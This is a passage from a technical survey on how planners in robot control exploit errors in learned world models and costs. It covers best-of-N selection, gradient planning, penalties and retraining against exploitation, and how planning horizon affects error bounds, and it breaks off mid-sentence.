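In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) report an independent test on 60 simulated manipulation tasks with safety rules, such as not touching a person's hand. They simulated each candidate for five steps and scored its progress and safety with a fixed formula instead of a learned function. They also put known errors into the simulation. One error shifted the predicted object positions by about 10 cm in random directions, and the others made the simulated arm respond too weakly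 or too strongly.

The table gives the share of runs that completed the task without breaking a rule, and the share that broke one. "Soft selection" draws one candidate at random, using exponential weights as MPPI does but without averaging the candidates. Its column shows results at a good temperature for each error.

| Simulation used for scoring | Best of 75: safe completion / violations | Soft selection from 75: safe completion / violations |
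|---|---|---|
| Exact | 49.8% / 4.5% | not reported |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% / 9.8% | 45.8% / 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% / 7.8% | 53.0% / 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% / 9.5% | 52.2% / 7.2% |

A single unselected action completed 43.8% of tasks safely and broke a rule in 10.3% of runs. Selecting actions with a flawed score therefore still helped slightly on average, though the errors cancelled most of the benefit. The declines that give the paper its title come from particular groups of tasks, which Khattar and colleagues chose after seeing the results. In one group, tasks near a person with the arm simulated as too strong, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, but the predicted score fell too. Placing a frying pan under position noise is a clearer example of the predicted score rising while true performance falls. Going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the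 average predicted score from 0.12 to 0.20, while the exact score of the same actions fell from 0.004 to $-0.001$.

A natural safeguard is to discard every action that the simulation predicts will break a rule, then pick the best of the rest. When Khattar and colleagues applied this filter to saved decisions with noisy positions, the number of unsafe actions that passed it and were chosen rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A larger set contains more unsafe actions that the simulation wrongly predicts are safe. No selection rule that relies on the same predictions can remove them, and any of them that also scores well on progress can be chosen.

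Soft selection improved the averages under all three errors, but Khattar and colleagues picked the temperatures after trying several on the same tasks. The optimizer's curse applies to that choice too, so the gains would probably be smaller on new tasks.

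## Do gradient-based planners exploit errors more, and what keeps plans realistic?

A sampling planner exploits an error only if one of its samples lands on it. A gradient planner doesn't depend on that chance, because it follows the slope of the predicted cost and changes the plan to lower that prediction, whether or not the true cost also falls.

Write $o(a)$ for the optimism of plan $a$, so that $\hat{C} = C - o$. A gradient planner moves in the direction

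$$-\nabla\hat{C}(a) = -\nabla C(a) + \nabla o(a).$$

The term $-\nabla C$ points towards lower true cost, and $\nabla o$ points towards greater optimism. The planner can compute only their sum.

When a plan brings the point on the line to $x=2.5$, the true cost $(x-1)^2$ has a slope of 3, so $-\nabla C = -3$ would push the point back towards the goal. But the optimism rises with a slope of 5, so the two terms sum to $+2$ and the planner moves on to the false minimum at $x=3$.

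### The resemblance to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered slightly to make a neural network give the wrong answer. The attacker computes how the network's output depends on each pixel, then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that moves the output toward the wrong answer. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) describes planning with a learned model as an adversarial attack on that model, with actions in place of pixels.

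The advantage of following the gradient over making random changes grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a plan has $n$ numbers and the predicted cost has a slope of size $g$ in each. Shifting every number by $\delta$ in the direction that lowers the predicted cost reduces it by about $n\delta g$, while shifting each one up or down at random typically changes it by only $\sqrt{n}\,\delta g$. For a plan of 140 numbers, the gradient's shift is about 12 times as effective. This makes gradient planners efficient when the slopes are right, but if the slopes are wrong, many small errors can add up to a large error in the predicted cost.

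An attacker normally keeps changes to the input too small for a person to notice. A planner has no such limit unless its designer adds one, so it can move its actions far from anything in the data. But an attacker is trying to make the model wrong, while part of each planning step can still lower the true cost.

### Ranking plans asks less of a model than improving them

A planner that picks the best of a fixed set of plans loses at most the difference between the largest and smallest errors in the set, by the equation for planning loss in the first section. A gradient planner is affected by how fast the error changes when the actions change slightly, and even a tiny error can change very fast.

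Suppose the true cost of ending at position $x$ is $(x-1)^2$, and the learned cost is $(x-1)^2 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The learned cost is never wrong by more than 0.01, so it correctly ranks a plan that ends at $x=0.5$ ahead of one that ends at $x=0$. But its slope at $x=0$ is $-2+10=8$, while the true slope is $-2$, so a gradient planner starting there would move away from the goal at $x=1$.

A test of prediction accuracy would barely detect this error. Training doesn't prevent it either. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* points out that training a model to predict the next state doesn't directly constrain its gradients.

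### Ninety gradient steps in a maze

*CriticJEPA* measures what this does to plans in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze. It uses H-JEPA, a three-level world model. The upper levels plan over longer stretches of time and set subgoals, and the bottom level chooses the robot's movements. H-JEPA's own planner draws random plans and improves them with up to 90 gradient steps.

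The team saved the simulator's complete state at 720 moments and, from those states, executed plans optimised with different numbers of gradient steps. They compared the model's predicted latent distance to the current subgoal with the distance the robot actually achieved. Since both distances use the same encoder, the gap between them measures prediction error, not whether latent distance is a good cost.

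Nearly all of the improvement in executed error came in the first 10 steps, when it fell from 25.3 to 23.0. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. Over the whole search, the predicted error fell by 10 but the executed error fell by only 1.9, so optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7.

The team also tested how well the same model ranks plans. At 300 saved states, they executed eight plans from each of three sources: the planner's gradient search, recorded action sequences that began in similar states, and a network trained to propose plans for the current goal.

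| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation with outcomes | Model picks the best plan | Executed error of its pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Picking at random would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time, so the model's scores were no use for ranking the optimised plans. Some of that loss is to be expected from any model, because search drives all the plans to a low predicted cost and plans with similar scores are harder to rank. But this doesn't explain the optimism, which was nine times as high for optimised plans as for recorded ones.

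Good ranking alone does not ensure low executed error. The model ranked the recorded actions most accurately, but its picks from them had the highest executed error because those actions had not been chosen for the current goal.

Extra search didn't fix the planner's failures. In three runs on the same 50 mazes, the planner solved 68%, 80% and 68%, but it solved 92% of the mazes at least once. With five times as many starting plans at the bottom level, the average was still 70%. In failed attempts, the planner placed 14.3% of its top-level subgoals within 0.8 metres of a wall, compared with 7.1% in successful attempts, and a few subgoals were inside walls.

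### Do sampling planners avoid the problem?

Gradient-based planners often exploit model errors more than sampling-based planners do when both use the same model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap* ran both kinds of planner on 50 new tasks in a simulated maze. With gradient planning, the gap between the predicted and simulated distance to the goal grew as the search went on, while with CEM there was almost no gap.

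Boney and colleagues found a larger difference on HalfCheetah. CEM earned an average return of 10,955, while planning with Adam, a standard gradient method, failed completely and drove the simulator into unstable states. On Cartpole, where each action is a single number instead of six, neither planner noticeably exploited the model. This fits the arithmetic above, although Cartpole is also easier to model.

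Sampling planners lose this advantage when they search a space that is mostly unlike the data. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) added an upper level to LeWorldModel that plans with macro-actions, vectors of 32 numbers that each summarise a short run of ordinary actions. The model was trained only on macro-actions that an encoder computed from real recordings, but CEM can choose any 32 numbers during planning. For goals 50 steps away, it tried 1,500 candidates in each of 40 rounds.

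The team compared the macro-actions CEM chose with those from recordings that had reached the goal. Each plan had two macro-actions, and the table gives the squared difference between the predicted latent states and the recorded ones.

| Macro-actions | Halfway state | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| From the recording | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Chosen by CEM | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The model predicted that CEM's plans would end closer to the goal than plans that had actually reached it. The halfway states in CEM's plans were far from the recorded ones. They also decoded to blurred pictures and made poor subgoals, which suggests that CEM had not simply found a different route. The robot reached the goal in 73.3% of trials with real recorded states as subgoals, and in 38.7% with CEM's halfway states.

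*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) found that a planner based on convex programming, which also uses gradients, was no more optimistic than MPPI or CEM, although it started from a sampled plan and used networks with limited gradients. Bakshi and Bose's experiments showed that sampling planners can also fail badly against rewards learned from preferences. Gradient planners reach a model's errors faster, especially when plans contain many variables, but a sampling planner can also reach them if it has enough candidates and nothing keeps those candidates near the data.

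### Penalising unfamiliar trajectories

Boney and colleagues proposed one of the earlier remedies, a penalty on trajectories unlike those in the planner's past experience. Ideally, the penalty would grow as a trajectory's probability $p$ under that experience falls. A gradient-based planner would then need the gradient of $\log p$, which is hard to compute for long sequences of states and actions.

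A denoising autoencoder supplies it indirectly. This is a neural network that receives recorded data with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the best possible network $g$ satisfies

$$g(w) = w + \sigma^2\,\nabla\log p(w),$$

where $w$ is a short stretch of states and actions and $p$ is the density of the noisy data. The correction $g(w)-w$ therefore points towards more familiar data, and it is usually larger for unfamiliar inputs. The planner adds $\alpha\,\|g(w)-w\|^2$ to its cost for every stretch of the plan, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

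Suppose the recorded positions on the line follow a normal distribution around $x=1$ with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise has the same standard deviation. The best network then moves any position halfway back towards $x=1$. The penalty is zero at the goal and $\alpha$ at $x=3$, where the learned cost is $-1$. Any $\alpha$ above 1 therefore gives the goal a lower total cost than the false minimum. Such a penalty would also keep the planner away from $x=3$ if the low cost there were real.

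The team's first test was a simulated chemical reactor with three valves, whose output the planner had to raise from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour. They trained the model on about half a million steps of operation and optimised a plan of 300 steps, or 900 valve settings. Without the penalty, the planned settings jumped abruptly, the reactor's behaviour departed from the model's prediction, and the pressure exceeded its limit. With the penalty, prediction and outcome stayed close, and the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than under a conventional controller designed by engineers.

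On HalfCheetah, the penalty made gradient planning work, with an average return of 12,796. It also raised CEM's average return from 10,955 to 12,967, but that gain is less certain because results varied by about 3,000. The planners had the exact reward function in these experiments, so the penalty protected them from errors in the dynamics model. It should also help when a learned cost is wrong in unfamiliar states, but not when it is wrong in familiar ones.

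The penalty is also a neural network, so a planner might exploit its errors too. Boney and colleagues argue that it won't, because a denoising autoencoder learns the slope of the log-probability directly. But in their experiments, they use the squared penalty above and differentiate through the network in the ordinary way, which weakens the argument.

With the penalty, HalfCheetah learned to run from its own experience within a few episodes, faster than with the unpenalised method. But it stopped improving after about 10 episodes and never reached the level the unpenalised method eventually achieved. A planner that avoids unfamiliar trajectories collects data similar to what it already has, so its model isn't trained on unfamiliar trajectories that might be better.

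### Retraining the model

Retraining is meant to remove the errors while leaving the search unrestricted. *Closing the Train-Test Gap* tests two retraining methods on a world model with a frozen image encoder.

Online world modelling trains the model on the plans that the gradient planner produces. One round goes as follows:

1. Take the start and end of a recorded trajectory and plan a route between them by gradient descent.
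2. Execute the plan in a simulator and encode the states it really reaches.
3. Add the result to the data and train the model on it.

Adversarial world modelling doesn't need a simulator. It takes a recorded step from latent state $z$ to $z'$ under action $a$, and looks for small changes to $z$ and $a$ that make the prediction as wrong as possible. It then trains the model $f_\theta$ to predict $z'$ anyway:

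$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\|f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\,a+\delta_a)-z'\big\|^2\Big].$$

Finding the worst changes exactly would be slow, so the method shifts every number in the input by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the error. A simple attack on image classifiers uses the same calculation. Training this way makes the prediction less sensitive to small changes in its inputs, which should smooth out ripples like those in the $\sin(1000x)$ example.

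The table gives success rates on 50 tasks each.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online training | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

With adversarial training, gradient planning matched or beat CEM in all four environments, using less than a tenth of the computing time. The 16-point gains on Push-T and Wall each amount to eight of 50 tasks. The method also raised LeWorldModel's success rate with gradient planning from 72% to 82% on Push-T and from 74% to 80% on Wall.

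The failure of online training is more surprising. It had no effect on two of the three tasks, and on PointMaze success rose but the gap between model and simulator stayed as large as before. Labels on the planner's own trajectories helped a great deal in the previous section's drawer experiments, but those labels corrected a learned reward, which a sampling planner then used.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap* concludes that rough slopes in the predicted cost cause most of the planning trouble, rather than missing data. Plots of the predicted cost support this, because adversarial training removed many of the local minima while online training hardly changed the shape. However, online training made only one pass over the planner's trajectories, and more rounds might have worked better.

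Adversarial training has drawbacks too. The altered action would have led to a slightly different state, so the model learns to ignore some small but real differences. In tests on Wall, large changes to the latent states significantly reduced success. The method also adds no information about places the data never covered. It would smooth the ripple on the line but wouldn't raise the broad false minimum at $x=3$.

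### Keeping the search near observed actions

A planner can also leave its model alone and restrict the plans it considers. Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *CLAW*, do this for a world model that learns from video without action labels. One network infers a latent action, a vector of 32 numbers that describes the change between two frames, and another predicts future frames from such vectors. Most vectors that CEM could sample match nothing in the videos. The planner therefore replaces each sampled vector $\tilde{z}$ with the nearest one from a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of observed latent actions,

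$$z = \arg\min_{z'\in\mathcal{Z}}\|\tilde{z}-z'\|,$$

before the world model predicts its outcome.

CLAW reached its goals in 57% to 68% of tests across four video games, and did better than three other latent-action models in all but one game. None of those comparisons changed the projection, so they don't show how much it contributed.

The projection makes each action realistic but not the whole plan. If the data for the point on the line include moves of $+1$ from many positions, three such moves in a row pass the check and still end at the false minimum. CLAW has a similar weakness. Ayalew and colleagues acknowledge that its model can predict changes that the game's rules would never allow.

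To restrict whole sequences, Caselli and colleagues encode stretches of recorded actions into a bank of macro-action sequences, and CEM samples candidates by making small random changes to sequences from the bank. They tested this on Push-T, both with regular replanning at the upper level and with a "staged" version that computes its subgoals once and follows them in order.

| Planner | Goal 25 steps away | 50 steps | 75 steps |
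|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one level | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Two levels, free search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Two levels, search near data | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| The same, staged | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

Staying near the data helped with distant goals. But at 50 steps, only the staged version of the two-level planner beat the original, and at 75 steps, following a fixed list of subgoals made it worse. For each entry, the team also chose whichever of several settings scored best on these same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat too high.

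The restriction can also exclude good plans. On Cube, where free search already worked, keeping plans with two macro-actions near the data lowered success from 69.3% to 54.7% in one setting with goals 25 steps away, and from 58.7% to 42.7% in another with goals 75 steps away. With a single macro-action, success fell little or not at all.

A variant that allowed only a fixed list of macro-actions shows that the restriction can be too tight. At 75 steps on Push-T, a list of 128 macro-actions raised success from 20% to 34%, but a list of 16 left it at 20%. At 50 steps, the list of 16 lowered success from 46% to 38%.

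*Back on Track* (2026) uses a milder restriction for a planner that takes over when a robot's usual policy gets stuck. CEM searches only in directions that the collected actions support, which reduces exploitation of the world model but doesn't eliminate it. The planner leaves the gripper command to the policy because that command is nearly binary, so random variations around it make little sense.

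### Learned proposals and short refinement

CriticJEPA trains a network to propose plans that suit where the robot is and where it needs to go, whereas a bank of recorded sequences stays the same regardless of either. The training data contain no rewards or goals, so the method treats the state reached by a recorded stretch of actions as if it had been the goal.

Several different plans can lead to the same goal, so the network has to produce a range of them. It uses flow matching, which turns random noise into plans. If $a_0$ is noise, $a_1$ is the recorded plan and $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1, the network receives the mixture $(1-\tau)a_0+\tau a_1$ and learns to predict $a_1-a_0$, the direction from the noise to the plan. To propose a plan, it starts from fresh noise and takes four steps in the directions it predicts, so different noise gives different plans.

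At each level of H-JEPA, the planner draws a set of proposals, runs each through the unchanged world model and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. On the 720 states from the earlier test, picking from 100 proposals gave an executed error of 20.2, compared with the gradient planner's best of 22.8.

A second version first improves every proposal with five gradient steps. To keep each plan $a$ near its proposal $a_{\text{prop}}$, it minimises

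$$\hat{C}(a) + \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\|a-a_{\text{prop}}\|^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the plan and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The final choice uses the predicted cost alone.

This anchor is weak, since moving every value by one unit adds only 0.1, while the predicted error in the earlier test fell by 10. The small number of refinement steps probably does more than the anchor to keep the plans close to their proposals. In one set of AntMaze tests, success was 84.0% with no refinement, 94.7% with two steps and 90.7% with twenty.

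| Task (levels in the model) | Gradient planner | One proposal | Best of many proposals | With five refinement steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (3) | 67.6% | 44.7% | 78.7% | 89.1% |
| Push-T (2) | 43.3% | 34.7% | 52.0% | 57.3% |
| Push-T (3) | 9.3% | 18.0% | 18.7% | 22.7% |
| Cube (2) | 49.3% | 100% | 100% | 92.0% |
| FourRoom (3) | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On AntMaze, the refined version used 26 times less computation than the gradient planner. Its gain there comes from combining proposals with the world model, since a single proposal did much worse than gradient planning. Even without refinement, the share of top-level subgoals inside walls fell from 2.31% to 0.31%.

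On Cube and FourRoom, by contrast, a single proposal solved every task without any check by the world model, so the improvement over gradient planning there comes from imitating the data. On the two-level Cube model, refinement lowered success to 92%. The refined version also drew fewer proposals, but one was already enough, so the gradient steps are the more likely cause.

The proposals can only be as varied as the recordings behind them, and five gradient steps change a plan only slightly. On 50 AntMaze tasks that the team generated after developing the method, the refined version succeeded 92% of the time. Those tasks had new starting points and goals, so the network can combine what it has learned in new ways. None of the experiments included a task whose only good solution was unlike anything in the data. On such a task, a planner that stays close to its proposals would be expected to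 do worse than an unrestricted search.

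## How does the planning horizon change the effect of errors?

A shorter horizon also keeps a plan near familiar states, because the plan has fewer steps in which to leave them. But it makes the planner rely more on its terminal cost, which is often a learned value function. The point on the line had no stage costs, so a longer horizon only made things worse. When the stage costs are accurate, a longer horizon reduces the harm a bad terminal cost can do.

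### How much a wrong terminal cost can hurt

Let $V^\ast(x)$ be the lowest possible true cost of everything that follows state $x$, with later costs discounted by $\gamma$ per step. If a controller follows plan $a$ for $H$ steps and acts perfectly afterwards, its true cost is

$$Q(a) = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,\ell(x_k,u_k) + \gamma^H V^\ast(x_H).$$

The equation for planning loss in the first section shows that if each of the planner's scores is off by at most $E_H$, a perfect search chooses a plan at most $2E_H$ worse than the best one.

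A controller that executes the whole plan can lose another $2E_H$ when it next plans, discounted by $\gamma^H$, and so on. Its worst total loss $D$ therefore satisfies $D \le 2E_H + \gamma^H D$, which gives

$$D \le \frac{2E_H}{1-\gamma^H}.$$

With a perfect model and exact stage costs, only the terminal cost can be wrong. If its error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, then $E_H=\gamma^H\varepsilon$ and the loss is at most $2\gamma^H\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^H)$. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2018) gives this bound. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is $198\varepsilon$ for a one-step horizon, $19\varepsilon$ for 10 steps and $3\varepsilon$ for 50.

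The bound also shows how much a value function can shorten the horizon. If stage costs lie between 0 and 1, the future cost lies between 0 and 100, so a terminal cost of zero can be wrong by up to 100. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 then takes a horizon of 528 steps. Using a value function accurate to within 1 as the terminal cost reduces this to 110 steps.

In simulation, Lowrey and colleagues used MPPI with an exact model to make a humanoid stand up from the floor. With a short horizon and no value function, the humanoid quickly sat up, but MPPI never found the movements needed to stand. With a value function learned from experience, the humanoid stood up. It still did so consistently when they removed all stage rewards and scored each plan only by the learned value of the state it reached after 64 steps.

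### Replanning can make the worst case worse

The calculation above assumes that the controller executes its whole plan. Lowrey and colleagues state the bound for a controller that replans after every step, but such a controller can lose $2E_H$ at every step, so its loss is only guaranteed to stay below $2E_H/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an error only in the terminal cost, the two guarantees are very different:

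| Horizon | Executes the whole plan | Replans after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | $198\varepsilon$ | $198\varepsilon$ |
| 10 steps | $19\varepsilon$ | $181\varepsilon$ |
| 50 steps | $3\varepsilon$ | $121\varepsilon$ |

A small example shows that the smaller bound can fail. A robot can wait at its starting position, at a cost of 1.9 per step, or move to a doorway at no cost. From the doorway it must continue to the goal and stay there, also at no cost. The true future cost is zero from the start, the doorway and the goal. The learned terminal cost is $-1$ at the doorway and 1 at the other two, so $\varepsilon=1$.

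With a two-step horizon, the plan that goes straight to the goal scores $0.99^2\times1=0.98$. The plan that waits once and then moves to the doorway scores $1.9-0.98=0.92$, so the planner chooses it. After waiting, the robot replans from the same place and waits again, so it never leaves. Its total discounted cost is 190, almost twice the smaller bound of 98.5. If it had executed both steps of its first plan, it would have incurred the 1.9 only once.

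Replanning caused a similar failure for the two-step planner on the line. Replanning is still useful because it corrects errors in the predicted state, but a longer horizon protects a replanning controller less than the usual formula suggests.

### Errors inside the horizon

If the model or the stage costs are wrong too, the errors add up along the plan. Let $\delta_k$ be the largest error in the predicted stage cost at step $k$, and let $\varepsilon$ now include any error from applying the terminal cost to a wrongly predicted state. Then

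$$E_H = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\delta_k + \gamma^H\varepsilon.$$

Suppose first that the stage cost has the same error $\delta$ at every step, as it might if the model were perfect. The sum is then $\delta(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$, which grows with the horizon. But dividing by $1-\gamma^H$ turns the loss bound into

$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^H},$$

and its first term is the same for every horizon. A controller with short plans makes the same stage-cost errors, only spread over more plans. A constant stage-cost error is therefore no reason to shorten the horizon of a controller that executes whole plans.

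Model errors usually grow with depth, because the model predicts each state from its own previous prediction. Suppose the error at step $k$ is $\delta_k=\delta\big(1-\tfrac{1+\gamma}{2}\gamma^k\big)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, it starts at $0.005\delta$, reaches $0.10\delta$ after 10 steps and $0.40\delta$ after 50, and levels off at $\delta$. The loss bound for executing whole plans then simplifies to

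$$\frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^H} + \delta\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term falls with the horizon and the second rises. With $\varepsilon=\delta=1$, the terms are:

| Horizon | Terminal-cost term | Model term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 1 | 199 |
| 5 | 39 | 5 | 44 |
| 15 | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| 50 | 3 | 40 | 43 |

The best horizon here is 15 steps, but it depends on which component is less accurate. It would fall to 5 steps if the terminal cost were ten times as accurate, and rise to 59 if it were ten times less accurate. A planner whose value function improves during training may therefore do better with a shorter horizon later in training.

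For a controller that replans at every step, the worst-case bound rises from 199 with a one-step horizon to 368 with a 15-step horizon, so the bound does not justify looking further ahead. In practice, such controllers often benefit from looking ahead, so the worst case is a poor guide to how they usually perform.

### Why the bounds are loose

Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, state a bound that contains all three errors. It assumes that for every state and action, the predicted probabilities of the next states differ from the true ones by at most $\alpha$ in total, and the predicted stage cost by at most $\alpha$. The learned terminal cost must be within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal one everywhere, and the search must be perfect. The loss is then at most

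$$2\left[\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma^{H-1})}{(1-\gamma^H)(1-\gamma)}\,\frac{\alpha H\,\Delta_\ell}{2} + \frac{\gamma^H\alpha H}{1-\gamma^H}\,\frac{\Delta_V}{2} + \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^H}\right],$$

where $\Delta_\ell$ and $\Delta_V$ are the ranges of the stage cost and of the value function. The first two terms come from the model and grow with $H$. The third comes from the stage cost and doesn't change with $H$. The last is the terminal-cost term from before, and because it has the same denominator, it needs the same caution for controllers that replan at every step.

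With stage costs between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the first two terms add up to $99\,\alpha H/(1-\gamma^H)$, including the factor of 2. This is $9{,}900\,\alpha$ for a horizon of one step and about $12{,}500\,\alpha$ for 50 steps. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the whole bound exceeds 100 at every horizon. No controller can lose more than 100 with these costs, so the bound is useless even when the model misplaces only a tiny share of the probability.

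The bound is pessimistic partly because of how it measures model error. If the system and the model are both deterministic, a prediction that is a millimetre off puts all the probability on the wrong state, and $\alpha$ takes its largest value, 2. The bound also assumes that the worst error occurs at every step and always favours the wrong plan. In practice, all the candidate plans share many of the errors, which cancel when the planner compares them. The term $\varepsilon$ also covers every state, including those far from the data, where a neural network's error may be enormous. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that the errors are usually unknown, so a designer cannot use the formula to set the horizon.

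### What happens when the horizon changes

*HaM-World* (2026) measures the trade-off on four simulated control tasks. Its planner uses CEM with a learned dynamics model, reward and value function, and normally looks 6 steps ahead. The experiment varied only the horizon, without retraining the networks. The table also gives the squared error of the predicted latent state after 3 and 20 steps, summed over the state's coordinates.

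| Task | Error after 3 → 20 steps | Return, 6 steps | Best horizon (return) | Return, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 1.2 → 9.5 | 184 | 14 (196) | 168 |
| Cartpole | 0.8 → 7.3 | 59 | 12 (64) | 62 |
| Reacher | 1.3 → 14.1 | 151 | 6 (151) | 126 |
| Finger | 0.7 → 11.6 | 254 | 6 (254) | 36 |

The best horizons on the four tasks were between 6 and 14 steps. Compared with the usual 6 steps, planning 20 steps ahead lowered the return by 8.8% on Cheetah, 16.3% on Reacher and 85.8% on Finger, and raised it by 4.8% on Cartpole. It also took three to five times as long. The prediction error grew 16-fold on Finger, 11-fold on Reacher, 9-fold on Cartpole and 8-fold on Cheetah. The tasks where it grew fastest had the shortest best horizons, which is consistent with the bounds, though four tasks is a small sample.

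Prediction errors may not explain the whole decline. The planner drew the same number of samples at every horizon, even though it had to choose more than three times as many actions at 20 steps. The networks had also learned from data collected by a six-step planner. Repeating the test with more samples at the longer horizons would show how much of the decline comes from weaker search.

*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) simulates a truck that chooses its speed and lane on a three-lane highway where other drivers react to it. Weak search is not an issue because the planner finds the best plan exactly by dynamic programming, which works backwards through a grid of possible positions, speeds and lanes. The planner predicts that other vehicles will keep their lane and their current acceleration.

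The team compared three terminal costs: zero, a value function learned by reinforcement learning, and a cost computed by simulating a simple driving rule for another 10 steps. The table gives the average cost per step over 100 episodes and the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Horizon | Zero terminal cost | Simulated 10 more steps | Learned terminal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234,519 (86%) | 65,159 (39%) | 1,475 (0%) |
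| 2 | 1,769 (0%) | 1,072 (0%) | 585 (0%) |
| 3 | 830 (0%) | 3,261 (1%) | 329 (0%) |
| 4 | 1,259 (0%) | 3,978 (2%) | 979 (0%) |
| 5 | 754 (0%) | 2,499 (1%) | 1,872 (1%) |

The learned terminal cost makes a large difference at a horizon of one step, where a planner without it usually crashes because one step is too short to show the need to brake. The evidence that three steps is the best horizon is much weaker. Costs varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,488 at three steps, so the difference between two and three steps could easily be chance. Without measurement noise, two steps did better than three, with a cost of 257 against 1,015. The higher cost at five steps includes one collision in 100 episodes.

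Simulating the driving rule for 20 steps instead of 10 raised the collision rate at every horizon, to between 2% and 4% for horizons of two to five steps. Under the driving rule, other vehicles never change lane, and this mistake has a larger effect in a longer simulation.

Hamze and colleagues present the learned cost as a way to avoid the heavy computation of long horizons, but it made planning slower. Planning three steps with it took 92 milliseconds, because the network was slow to evaluate, while planning five steps with a zero terminal cost took 18. The truck also drove about 1.5 metres per second slower with the learned cost.

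### How planning can hide errors in the value function

In these experiments, the terminal cost stayed fixed while the horizon changed. Many robots instead learn the value function while planning with it, so the planner also determines which of the value function's errors training can correct.

TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang introduced in 2023, is a widely used system of this kind. It jointly learns an encoder, a latent dynamics model, a reward function, a policy, and an action-value function $Q(z,u)$, which estimates the future return after action $u$ in latent state $z$. Because higher values are better, the dangerous errors are overestimates. In the usual configuration, the planner runs six rounds of MPPI over three-step plans. Each round scores 512 plans, 24 of them proposed by the policy, and uses the best 64. At the end of each plan, the policy picks one more action and $Q$ scores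 it.

The robot executes the planner's actions, but the target that trains $Q$ uses the policy's action:

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(z',u'), \qquad u' \sim \pi(z').$$

If $Q$ overestimates the value of an action in $z'$, the policy, which is trained to maximise $Q$, learns to choose that action. The inflated value enters the target and spreads to earlier states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would soon try the action and receive a lower reward than predicted, and training would lower the estimate. In TD-MPC2, the planner may use its model to find that another action is better, so the robot never tries the overrated action and never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

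*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which looking ahead keeps a value error from being corrected. In a graph of six states, two of them final, the value estimate for one final state is too high. Starting from the left side, a planner that looks one step ahead finds a reward of 10 and correctly goes to the other final state, so it never visits the overrated state or corrects its value. When it later starts on the right, the wrong value misleads it. A controller that followed the value estimates alone would have gone to the overrated state at once and corrected the estimate.

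The team then compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy really earned over 100 episodes:

| Task | Numbers per action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid sliding task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid running task | 61 | 2,159% |

On the running task, the estimate was more than 22 times the policy's true return. But these figures compare the estimates with the return of the policy alone. The planner's return is usually higher, so the estimates would look less extreme as predictions of the whole system's return. The percentages are also high partly because the policy's return is so low on the hardest tasks.

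A longer horizon eventually reduced the overestimate on the running task. With a one-step horizon, it grew almost steadily through two million training steps. With a three-step horizon, it rose faster at first but then slowed, and the robot ended with a higher return. The planner can still use a value function that is badly wrong in absolute terms, because the function affects its choice only through differences in value between the final states of candidate plans.

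Lin and colleagues also argue from theory that the gap between planner and policy builds up during training. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the gap after each round of training, and part of that limit is the previous gap multiplied by $(1+\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma^H)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a three-step horizon, this factor is about 66. The measurements are better evidence than the theorem, because an upper limit allows the gap to grow quickly but doesn't show that it does.

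### Bringing the policy closer to the planner

If the trouble comes from the difference between the planner and the policy, making them more alike should help. Lin and colleagues do this by storing the planner's action distribution $\mu$ with every step the robot takes. The policy then learns to minimise

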